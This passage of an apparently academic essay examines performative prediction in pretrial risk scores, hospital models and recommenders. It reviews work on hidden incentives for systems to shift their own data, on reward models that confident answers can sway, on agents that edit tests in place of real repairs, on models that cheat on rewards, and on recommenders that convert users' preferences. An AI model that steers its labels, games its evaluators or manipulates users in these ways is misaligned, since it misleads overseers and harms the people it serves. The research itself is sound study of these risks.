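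Courts have reason to worry, because good calibration looks the same whether a risk score only predicts rearrests or helps cause them. Perdomo remarks that someone who saw only the data might conclude that the predictor had no influence on outcomes and was just very accurate.

### A harmful model with good accuracy

Developers also check discrimination, which is how well a model separates people who have the outcome from people who don't. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, with ties counting as half. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that the AUC can rise because using the model harms people.

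In one example, a hospital has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only patients with good predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws it from the people it was helping.

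In an example with invented numbers, 30 of 50 patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without treatment. Of 50 with fast tumours, 20 survive with treatment and 10 without it.

| | Survivors, slow tumours | Survivors, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 0.60 |
| After the model, only slow tumours treated | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.71 |

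Ten more people die within six months, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. In their own simulations, which don't assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues find harmful models whose AUC rises by more than 0.1. Conversely, if doctors give an effective drug to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of these patients have one, and the AUC falls because the treatment worked.

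The same reasoning applies to detention, where an evaluator could reach opposite conclusions about the same score by changing the follow-up period. Suppose a court that used to release everyone starts to detain high scorers, and detention affects them as it affected the marginal defendants in Philadelphia and Miami. If the label counts arrests after the case ends, high scorers will have more of them than before and the AUC will rise. If it counts arrests while the case is open, high scorers will have fewer and the AUC will fall.

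A calibration check would have caught the hospital's mistake, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20 percent of them now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the historical data and stays calibrated once doctors use it, it has not improved treatment decisions.

The proof is short. Let q₀(x) be the outcome rate for patients with feature x under the old treatment policy, and q₁(x) the rate under the new one. Calibration before deployment means that the prediction equals q₀(x), and calibration afterwards means that it equals q₁(x), so the two rates are the same. The difference between them is

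q₁(x) − q₀(x) = (change in the share treated at x) × (effect of treatment at x)

This is zero only if the doctors treat these patients as they did before or the treatment does not affect these patients' outcomes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. With richer features, people who respond differently to treatment can receive the same prediction. The PSA sorts everyone into six levels, so detention could raise rearrests for some people at a level and lower them for others without changing the level's average. The score would then remain calibrated even though it had changed many people's outcomes.

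The theorem also covers only the outcome used as the label. In Philadelphia and Miami, detention had no detectable effect on rearrest over two years. A score that predicts rearrest within two years could therefore lead courts to jail more people like those defendants and stay calibrated, regardless of how detention affected their employment.

Perdomo's calibrated predictor is consistent with this theorem because it has to match only the data gathered while it is in use. Together, these results suggest that the timing of a calibration check matters a great deal. If developers leave a model unchanged, a loss of calibration when people start to use it is a sign of influence, although a change in policing could also cause this loss. If developers retrain the model before checking, they restore its calibration and remove the sign.

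### Raters, users and environments in the same notation

The theory applies even to models that have no influence on outcomes. In that case, D is the same for every θ, ε is zero, and the stable and optimal models are both the one that an ordinary fit would find. The theory therefore doesn't need the claim in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That claim is too strong, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing.

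A recommender fits the notation easily. The user's history and the available items are x, the estimated chance of a click is the prediction, and the click is y. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a video service as an example of a self-fulfilling prediction. The service predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

Changes in taste are harder to fit, because the basic version of D assigns the same data to a model whenever anyone deploys it. Someone who has watched chess videos for a month may not respond to the next one as a newcomer would. Researchers have extended the theory to let D depend on every model deployed so far, and Farina and Perdomo's result about random choice also holds for that version. The result then guarantees only that no other model would have done better on clicks from users whose tastes the earlier models had helped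 to form.

For an assistant, x is the request, the written answer takes the place of the prediction, and y is the rater's choice. But the reward model, not the answer, predicts that choice. The reward model affects raters only through the assistant that developers train on its scores, much as a risk score affects defendants only through judges. A full description therefore needs two sets of parameters, one for the reward model and one for the assistant.

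For an agent, x is the task and the starting state of its environment, the actions take the place of the prediction, and y is the reward. Perdomo and colleagues observe that any problem in performative prediction can be recast as reinforcement learning, but they prefer not to because the more general setting hides the structure that makes their theorems possible. Here we do the reverse and put an agent into their framework. Let θ be the parameters that determine the agent's actions, D(θ) be the distribution of everything that happens when it acts, and the loss be the negative of the reward. The performative optimum is then the agent with the highest average reward.

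Stability is uninformative in this case because every agent is stable, including one that does nothing. Once an episode is on record, its reward is fixed, and no other choice of θ would change the loss on that record. The convergence theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires curvature and the loss on fixed data is flat. The theory of retraining, which is most of what a court could use from the framework, is therefore no help in analyzing an agent.

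Assistants and agents pose a further difficulty because they are supposed to have some influence on their labels. A better answer should get a higher rating, and a real repair should make the software tests pass. D(θ) shows that the labels would change, but it doesn't distinguish a correct answer from a merely persuasive one, or a repair from an edit to the tests. Distinguishing them requires a gold label or some other information from outside the framework.

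### Does training exploit the response?

The main objection to the unified view is that D(θ) describes how data respond to a model, but not whether training exploits that response. Two video services could have identical users and so identical distribution maps. One refits its click predictor every night to the previous day's log. The other tries small variations of its model and keeps those that increase viewing over the following month. Only the second service's training selects for changing what users want.

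Defenders of the framework can reply that performative optimality already covers this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, taking as a baseline the data produced by the current model φ:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on data from D. They call it learning when a model reduces the part before the brackets by fitting current data better, and steering when it reduces the part in brackets by moving the data to where its loss is lower. If the coin's forecaster raises its forecast from 75 to 83.3 percent, the fit to current data gets worse by about 0.007, but steering reduces the error by about 0.011. A platform can likewise lower its loss by learning what its users like or by pushing them towards what is easier to predict or more profitable to sell.

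This reply settles whether the theory can describe steering. It doesn't settle which systems will steer, and for that we have to look at how developers update θ. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* works out the slope of the performative risk:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) · ∇log p(z; θ)]

The averages are over data from D(θ), and p(z; θ) is the probability of seeing case z when θ is in use. The first term improves the fit to the current data, and the second makes low-loss cases more likely to occur. Ordinary retraining uses only the first term because it treats the data as fixed. It can still change outcomes, as a retrained risk score does, but it doesn't choose a model because of the changes that model will cause.

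A court could hardly use the steering term even if it wanted to, because it would have to know how each possible table of points would change the arrest record, and it has tried very few tables. According to Kim and Perdomo, every method available in 2022 for finding performatively optimal models needed strong assumptions about how outcomes respond to the model.

For an agent, the reverse is true. The fitting term is zero because the reward on a recorded episode doesn't depend on θ, so training relies entirely on the steering term. Developers can estimate this term easily because the environment's workings don't depend on θ. They need to know only how likely the agent was to take each action, which they can get from the agent's program. Standard policy gradient methods do this calculation after every batch of episodes.

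Developers use the fitting term to train the reward model, then the steering term to train the assistant. The steering acts on the reward model's score, and raters are involved again only when they judge a new batch of answers. If developers fitted the reward model but never trained an assistant on it, D(θ) for the raters would be the same, but nothing would push the answers towards habits that sway raters.

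## The view that what matters is whether training rewards influence

Fitting a risk score to past records does not reward it for changing later records, whereas reinforcement learning can reward an agent for its influence. On the rival view, this difference matters more than how strongly the labels respond to the system's outputs.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that supports this view. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under the example's formula, three forecasts are accurate after readers react: 10, 60 and 90 percent. If the developers repeatedly replace the forecast with the chance of a run that it produced, the forecast moves to 10 percent from any start below 60 percent and to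 90 percent from any start above it, but the procedure itself favours neither result.

Suppose instead that the developers try every forecast and keep the one with the smallest average squared error. By the same formula, they will choose a forecast of 100 percent, which makes the chance of a run 94.6 percent. The error is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of either 10 or 90 percent. The bank and the readers are the same as before, but only the search for the smallest error favors a forecast because it makes a panic likely.

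The winning forecast is also wrong by more than 5 points. Such errors are common in simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) also shows that the usual ways of scoring forecasts can fail to reward accuracy when forecasts change outcomes.

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

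*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) supplies most of the vocabulary for this view. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's future data caused by the system's own behaviour. The change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer and so changes the data it later receives.

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve measured performance. It is revealed if a system with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour from the training method more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

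A news service might measure its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. Accuracy would improve if the readers who are hard to predict left, so there is an incentive to drive them away. Training that treats each click separately hides this incentive. If the service also runs several versions and keeps the most accurate one each month, this selection reveals the incentive, because a version that has lost its unpredictable readers is more likely to be kept. Even then, the versions might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles drive those readers away.

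A risk score can have a hidden incentive too. When the court in Section 3 began to detain high scorers, the score's AUC rose if the label counted arrests after the case ended. Getting high scorers detained would therefore improve the score's performance on that measure. Fitting the score to old records hides this incentive but doesn't remove it, so developers could reveal it by changing how they train or choose scores, even if they kept the same measure of performance.

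Hiding an incentive also differs from forbidding the behaviour, because a recommender with no revealed incentive to change people's tastes may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping tastes fixed, since people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### How to read an incentive from a diagram

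Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, find incentives with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has one node for the system's decision, at least one for its utility (the performance that training tries to raise) and others for whatever else matters. Arrows run from causes to effects. For a recommender that aims for clicks, part of the diagram looks like this:

posts shown → reader's opinions → clicks

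posts shown → clicks

The test is whether a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable in question, to the utility. Here one path passes through the reader's opinions, so the recommender may gain by changing them. The reader's earlier opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions, so the recommender cannot gain by changing them.

To define the incentive formally, suppose the recommender follows its best policy, but the reader's opinions are what they would have been after some other choice of posts. If this changes the expected number of clicks under every best policy, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that no such incentive can exist without a path, and that for any diagram with a path, the incentive exists for some set of numbers.

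We can draw a risk score in the same way, with the choice of points as the decision:

points → fit to past records

points → judges' decisions → later arrests

No arrow leads from later arrests to the fit, because the past records were complete before anyone chose the points. The points may change many people's lives, but those changes don't improve the fit. If the developers instead chose points by their accuracy on later arrests, that accuracy would become the utility, and a path would lead to it from the points through the judges' decisions. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) write in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different training methods can lead to different diagrams.

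One way to remove the recommender's incentive is to reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts, rather than for real ones. The reader's later opinions then no longer affect the reward. An assistant's reward model plays a similar role. But Everitt and colleagues require the separate model to predict what the original user would have clicked, without including the effects of earlier influence. A reward model doesn't meet this requirement if it was fitted to the choices of raters whom a confident tone had already swayed.

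A diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is or whether a particular training method would reveal it, and any conclusion drawn from it depends on its arrows being correct. Krueger and colleagues therefore tested training methods directly.

### A bad forecast that pays off on the next step

They built two tests so simple that a system would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. In one, a predictor repeatedly forecasts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero. It has no other information, so the most accurate forecast for each is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly 0 on the next step.

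Suppose A and B both normally have a variance of 1. Forecasting 0 for both gives an average squared error of 1 for each number, or 2 in total. Forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for B raises the error on B to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on A, so the total falls to about 1.25. The developers still want the predictor to forecast 0 for both, because the other strategy reduces the error by making the task easier, not by forecasting better.

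Ordinary gradient descent passed this test. It adjusts the forecast to reduce the error on the current step, where 0.5 is a worse forecast for B than 0. The benefit of forecasting 0.5 arrives a step later, so gradient descent doesn't take it into account.

The results changed when the researchers added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners at once, usually to find good settings such as the size of each update. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, PBT replaces the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including what they have learned, and randomly varies the settings. PBT is an outer loop that selects among learners while ordinary training, the inner loop, adjusts each one.

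Random variation can push a learner's forecast for B above 0.5. A then becomes easier for that learner, so PBT is more likely to copy it. With large populations, PBT often produced learners that were less accurate on B but made A easier, even though the inner loop still didn't account for the future and the loss hadn't changed.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The reward in each round depends on both moves:

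| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the agent's current reward and subtracts a full point from its reward in the next round. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Training gave no weight to future rewards, so the agent should have learned to defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent has learned to give up reward now to improve its later situation.

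Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning almost always defected. With PBT they often cooperated, especially in large populations and with short intervals. They did so even when PBT compared only the rewards from a single round, which is surprising because cooperating never increases an agent's reward in the same round.

An example adapted from Krueger and colleagues helps explain this. Five agents cooperate and each get 0 per round. One switches to defecting and gets 1/2, so PBT copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy gets 1/2, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector gets −1/2. A round later both defectors get −1/2 while the three cooperators still get 0, and PBT begins to replace the defectors. Cooperation survives because cooperators' own past moves usually put them in a better situation.

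The researchers ran two control experiments to separate the possible causes. When they replaced PBT with an outer loop that maximised total reward, agents learned to cooperate only if the total covered more than one round. A long horizon in the outer loop can therefore reveal the incentive by itself.

The other control used Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each move and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. It had no outer loop and gave no weight to the future. If the previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that has settled into one move has usually just made that move, so one that keeps defecting usually gets −1/2 and one that keeps cooperating usually gets 0. The estimates for the two moves can end up almost equal, and 10 of 30 agents kept cooperating most of the time.

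Those failures occurred only when the researchers gave each agent an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment provides little evidence about how often such failures would occur in practice, but it shows a gap in the argument that a system is safe if it gets no credit for future results. The agents' estimates came from situations that their own habits had produced, much like the self-confirming score of 40 in Section 2.

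### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. By assumption, showing a reader an article makes readers of that type more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them, and makes them more interested in similar articles. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

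The researchers compared 20 recommenders trained normally with 20 trained under PBT, which copied the most accurate ones every ten steps, and ran the comparison 20 times. PBT raised accuracy faster. It also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of readers sooner. One type of reader typically dominated the service after a few hundred steps.

A more accurate recommender might change its readers more even if training didn't select for change, so recommenders should be compared with others of similar accuracy. Those trained with population-based training (PBT) caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could exploit the incentive to change readers. This held as long as the service started with a nearly even mix of readers and that mix changed faster than readers'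 interests.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the outer loop no longer favours learners that do this. In the two small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without PBT. The main exception was a population of ten agents with an interval of one step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

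The method did not work in the news service, where readers changed about as fast and as much as before. Without PBT, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies diverge as each recommender changes its own readers, so what works for one audience may not work for the next. A real platform would have this problem from the start, since no two groups of users are identical.

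### From toy tests to real training

These experiments show that changing the training method can reveal an incentive even when the performance measure stays the same. We can't infer from them how often real systems have such an incentive or how strong it is, because the researchers built the influence into each environment and chose its size. PBT is also a stronger outer loop than most, since it copies what learners have learned as well as their settings. Failing the small tests was associated with greater shifts in the news service, but that evidence comes from one simulation by the same researchers.

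Published reruns of these tests on the methods that now train language models are hard to find. The closest recent result, on planning, comes from *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to gather information over several steps and varied how much credit each step received for later rewards. With no such credit, the models behaved much like planners that look one step ahead. They came closer to the best long-run plan once later rewards kept somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of their weight with each step of delay. Training therefore determined how far ahead these models planned, though the experiment didn't let them influence their own labels.

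A theoretical result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes it harder to separate fitting from reinforcement. A recommender predicts how long a viewing session will last after each possible recommendation, shows the video with the highest prediction, and then retrains on the log. The paper's example is YouTube in 2016, which aimed for watch time per session. Each round of training only fits the model to the log, and each recommendation follows the current predictions.

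Suppose one video holds a viewer for ten minutes, and then the viewer leaves. Another holds the viewer for five minutes but leads to an hour of similar videos. Logged sessions are longer after the five-minute video, so the next version of the recommender recommends it. As the recommender also learns what to show afterwards, those sessions become longer still, and a later version predicts a longer session when it recommends the five-minute video. Repeatedly fitting predictions and then choosing the video with the highest one is a standard way to do reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy with the longest sessions, including any that are longer because the recommender changed what viewers want.

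The proof assumes simpler conditions than those on a real platform, where audiences change for other reasons, long-run predictions are often poor, and the platform rearranges recommendations to add variety. When the paper appeared, no one had studied how much these complications weaken the effect. Even so, developers can't rule out a revealed incentive just because they never used a method called reinforcement learning. They also need to check whether the system chooses the option with the highest predicted long-run label and then learns from the result.

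A pretrial risk score reports a prediction but doesn't choose the decision that would maximise or minimise it. A tool would be more like the recommender if it recommended release or detention, whichever had the lower predicted arrest rate, and its developers kept refitting it to the results.

### Steering without training for it

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, identifies four ways in which a predictor could come to steer outcomes although its developers never trained it on the effects of its predictions:

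- The model searches among possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to do so.
- Some other pressure, such as PBT or economic competition, selects for predictors that steer.
- The model learns only from historical data but generalises in an unexpected way when its predictions begin to affect outcomes.
- Developers create a powerful model by some process other than gradient-based updates.

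A hospital example shows the possible harm. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without this care and 20 percent with it. Ordinary retraining would make the prediction swing back and forth across the threshold, like the flipping score in Section 2. But the prediction with the smallest average squared error is exactly 70 percent, so these patients don't get the extra care and nine in ten of them die. The error at 70 percent is 0.13, compared with 0.41 for a prediction slightly above the threshold.

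The PSA is a table of points for nine facts, so it can't search or generalise in unexpected ways. It also isn't a powerful model built by some unusual process. Selection could still be a concern, because people can choose between versions of a score even if the score has no intelligence.

### Could agencies select for self-confirming scores?

Risk scores aren't trained to influence outcomes, but agencies and vendors decide which ones to keep. If they keep the versions that validate well on records gathered while those versions were in use, their choices form an outer loop that can favor scores that influence outcomes. For example, the survival model in Section 3 ranked patients better after its use had deprived some of them of useful treatment, and the hospital could have kept it for its improved AUC.

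Some evidence from AI training suggests that selection can work like this. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) considers developers who know about only one of the ways their models cheat. They subtract twice the rate of cheating they can detect from each model's recorded reward, then choose the model with the highest result. Among models not trained with the paper's own method, they pick one that cheats on 28 percent of its attempts. Wahi (2026) argues more generally, in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, that choosing among a model's outputs can exploit an evaluator's mistakes just as further training can. In both cases, though, the selection exploits a faulty measure, and nobody's behaviour has to change.

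For risk scores, even the direction of the selection depends on the measure. The invented group from Section 2 has an arrest rate of 30 percent after release and 40 percent after detention, and the court detains anyone who scores 35 or more. Suppose three counties use versions that score the group at 30, 35 and 40. The 35 leads to detention and a recorded rate of 40 percent, so it looks miscalibrated. The 30 leads to release and the 40 to detention, so both match their recorded rates and look perfectly calibrated. An agency that selects on calibration would drop the 35 and have no reason to prefer the 30 to the 40.

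If the agency compares squared errors instead, the score of 30 has the lower error (0.21 against 0.24), so selection favours release. With rates of 60 and 80 percent, as in an example in Section 3, selection would favour detention. If the label covers only the period until the case ends, detention lowers the AUC, as in Section 3, so selection on AUC would disfavour scores that lead to detention.

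Selection would also need to be strong enough to matter. PBT revealed incentives most often with large populations and short intervals, but a court has few scores to choose from and may use one for years. By the rough estimate in Section 2, an advisory score changes recorded arrest rates by less than half a percentage point. If about 20 percent of defendants have a new arrest, an agency would need records on roughly 50,000 people under each of two versions to distinguish a half-point difference from chance.

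Krueger and colleagues tested no risk scores, and Hudson names economic competition only as a possible route. The claim that courts have selected self-confirming scores is therefore inferred from how selection works and has no direct evidence. Agencies' files could supply that evidence if they recorded which versions officials considered, how each performed in use and why officials dropped the others.

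## The view that some influenced labels have no neutral version: recommenders and changing preferences

An agency that learned its risk score had influenced the arrest record would at least know what it needed to estimate, which is what would have happened if Dana had been released. That may be hard to estimate once she is in jail, but everyone who knew the facts would agree on the answer.

On this view, a video service that influences its training labels has a harder problem than a court does, because a court can in principle correct an influenced label, while the service may have no correct label to recover. Suppose a user, Maya, had no interest in chess until the service showed her chess videos for a month, and now she clicks on them eagerly. The service could train its next model on what she would have clicked on a month ago, on what she clicks on now, or on what she would click on today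 if she had spent the month elsewhere. Even if the developers knew all three, no further data about Maya would determine which one they should use.

### A recommender that converts its user

The fullest argument for this view is in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the paper behind the YouTube example in Section 4. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a single reward function, which scores an action in the same way whenever it happens. The paper instead assumes a separate reward function for each cognitive state c that a person could be in, where c covers anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Two functions describe the setting:

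R_c(s, a, s′) = the reward that a person in cognitive state c gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′

T(s′, c′ | s, c, a) = the chance that action a leads to world s′ and cognitive state c′

The second function lets an action change the person who judges it.

In the paper's main example, a recommender repeatedly chooses between showing Bob conspiracy content and leaving him alone. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to his original state if the recommender leaves him alone for a step. His scores depend on his state:

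| | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob also applies his scores to the other's life. The original Bob wants no conspiracy content even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and the converted Bob wants it even if he stops being one.

Over ten steps, leaving Bob alone is worth 100 under his original reward function and −1,000 under the one he has after converting. Showing him the content every time is worth −1,000 under the original and 1,000 under the later one. The paper calls such a problem normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

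When a recommender is trained on total engagement, each click reflects Bob's preferences at the time. If it shows him conspiracy content throughout, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Leaving him alone would bring only 100, so it converts him. Even over three steps, converting him brings 100 instead of 30. The paper proves a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't change back. If the change would eventually bring a higher average reward than any policy that avoids it, maximising total reward over a long enough period favours the change.

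### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Engagement at each moment is only one possible objective. The paper compares it with seven others and finds a fault in every one.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge the system | What happens to Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It converts him | Rewards changing people into easier ones to please |
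| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to the whole period | It converts him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It leaves the original Bob alone but keeps a converted Bob converted | Locks in the starting preferences, or sacrifices the later person to them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | It leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
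| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | It leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step | It leaves the original Bob alone but keeps a converted Bob converted | Can still reward influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | It depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change the person away from that set |
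| Unanimous improvement (ParetoUD) | All those the person could come to have | It leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

The paper points out that the usual form of RLHF resembles aiming for final reward, even though that may look like an odd goal. Raters judge an answer after reading it, when any effect it has on them has already happened.

An assistant that maximizes initial reward can change a person's preferences and make them unhappy. This objective seems to protect people, since the system gains nothing by changing preferences that never enter its score, but the paper gives a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and once he is a poet he dislikes the life. He now gives each further step a score of −10, but by his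 original preferences the assistant should go on encouraging him.

Short horizons removed some incentives in Section 4, but they fail with clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward but makes readers distrust later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead doesn't count the lost trust, so it gives clickbait to any reader who still trusts it. A system with a longer horizon would count that loss, and according to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

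The paper's proposal, unanimous improvement, allows influence only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without making it worse for another. A language tutor might pass easily if the pupil wants the lessons beforehand and is glad of them afterwards. For Bob, only inaction passes, and the paper suggests that in such cases developers reconsider whether to build the system at all.

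### The same numbers with a different story

The paper's strongest reason to doubt that a ninth objective could avoid these faults is a case with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100. Exercise makes her energetic, and she then rates a nudge 100, even for times when she is tired and won't want it.

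Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would stop the recommender from converting Bob. Any objective that uses only the scores and the rules of change has to treat the two cases alike, so these people would think it gets one of them wrong. The paper accepts that its argument partly depends on leaving out whatever makes exercise different from conspiracy theories, but answers that developers would find it very hard to collect everything relevant from people in the form of rewards. A training log of clicks or ratings contains the scores and little else, so developers would need another source for their judgement about which changes are acceptable.

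Another reply is that the original Bob should have given a more extreme score. If conversion would be a disaster for him, he could have scored it at −1,000, and then converting him would not raise the total score over ten steps. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, the original Bob could make his more extreme again, and so on without end. Adding the two Bobs' scores assumes that the scores share a scale, and nothing in the records shows that they do.

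Risk scores don't have this difficulty. Jail may change Dana in many ways, but it doesn't change what counts as an arrest.

### Choosing which changes are safe

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had earlier proposed a more practical approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They suggest that developers predict induced preference shifts, the changes a recommender causes in users' preferences, before deploying it. Developers would then penalise the recommender in training for shifts that differ too much from those they consider safe.

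The prediction starts from logs of what users saw and what they chose. A neural network takes a user's history and estimates their current preferences. The logs don't contain preferences, so the researchers assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices, and train the network until its estimates make the users' real choices likely. To try out a new recommender, they let it pick items for a simulated user. They then draw a choice from the estimated preferences, add it to the history and repeat.

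They then judge the items the user picks by three sets of preferences at once:

score = appeal to current preferences + appeal to initial preferences + appeal to "natural" preferences

If a recommender has drawn Maya into chess, the chess videos she picks will score well on the first term and badly on the second. Her natural preferences are the ones she would have developed if the recommender had shown her items at random. Carroll and colleagues write that the ideal comparison would be with a user who could see and take in all the available content. No such user exists, but showing items at random at least removes the recommender's control over what Maya sees.

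They tested the method on simulated users, who gradually adopt whatever tastes the feed seems likely to satisfy. The table compares two recommenders that both plan for the long run:

| Appeal of the chosen items to | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
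| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, users ended up choosing items that their earlier selves would, on average, have slightly disliked. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by 30 percent, which a company that depends on engagement would consider a substantial loss. The higher total is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to raise it.

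Developers can't see users' real preferences, so they would have to train and judge a recommender with estimated ones. When the researchers did this, the estimates gave the unpenalised recommender a total of 7.17, when its real total was 3.36. The two recommenders were still ranked correctly, but it is unknown whether they would be with real people. The researchers deliberately set up the simulation so that a long-run recommender would benefit from changing users' tastes, and they assumed a formula for users' choices that was close to the truth.

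More fundamentally, neither baseline is neutral. Using initial preferences as the baseline penalises any new interest, including one Maya would have picked up from a friend. The random recommender also changes people. In the simulation, its users' tastes drifted towards the region opposite the one the unpenalised recommender pushed them into. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their safe shifts are only a cautious selection and that the penalty will sometimes punish harmless changes. They weight the two baselines equally as a hedge. Developers who use the method still have to decide whose preferences count, but they have to write that decision down as a baseline and a weight.

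### Do feeds change attitudes or only behaviour?

How much this matters depends on how much real feeds change people. Simulations can't show that, because the influence is built into them, as it was with the news service in Section 4. The best experiments on real users measure political attitudes rather than tastes in videos. Most measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

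The first large experiments suggested that feeds affect people's behavior but not their attitudes. Researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users and published the results in 2023. The changes strongly affected which political content users saw and engaged with, according to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025). But *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that polarized attitudes did not fall when users saw fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. Returning users to a chronological feed made no difference to these attitudes either.

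Later experiments used a browser extension that rearranges the feed on the user's own computer, so they did not need a platform's permission. Piccardi and colleagues used one on X for ten days to move posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Ranking these posts lower reduced affective polarization, and ranking them higher increased it. The effect was about 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100.

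Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and much longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a US presidential election. Chance assigned 2,729 of them to the platforms' usual ranking and the rest to one of five alternatives:

- The extension moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
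- It did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- It replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- It replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- It added news from 95 credible outlets across the political range.

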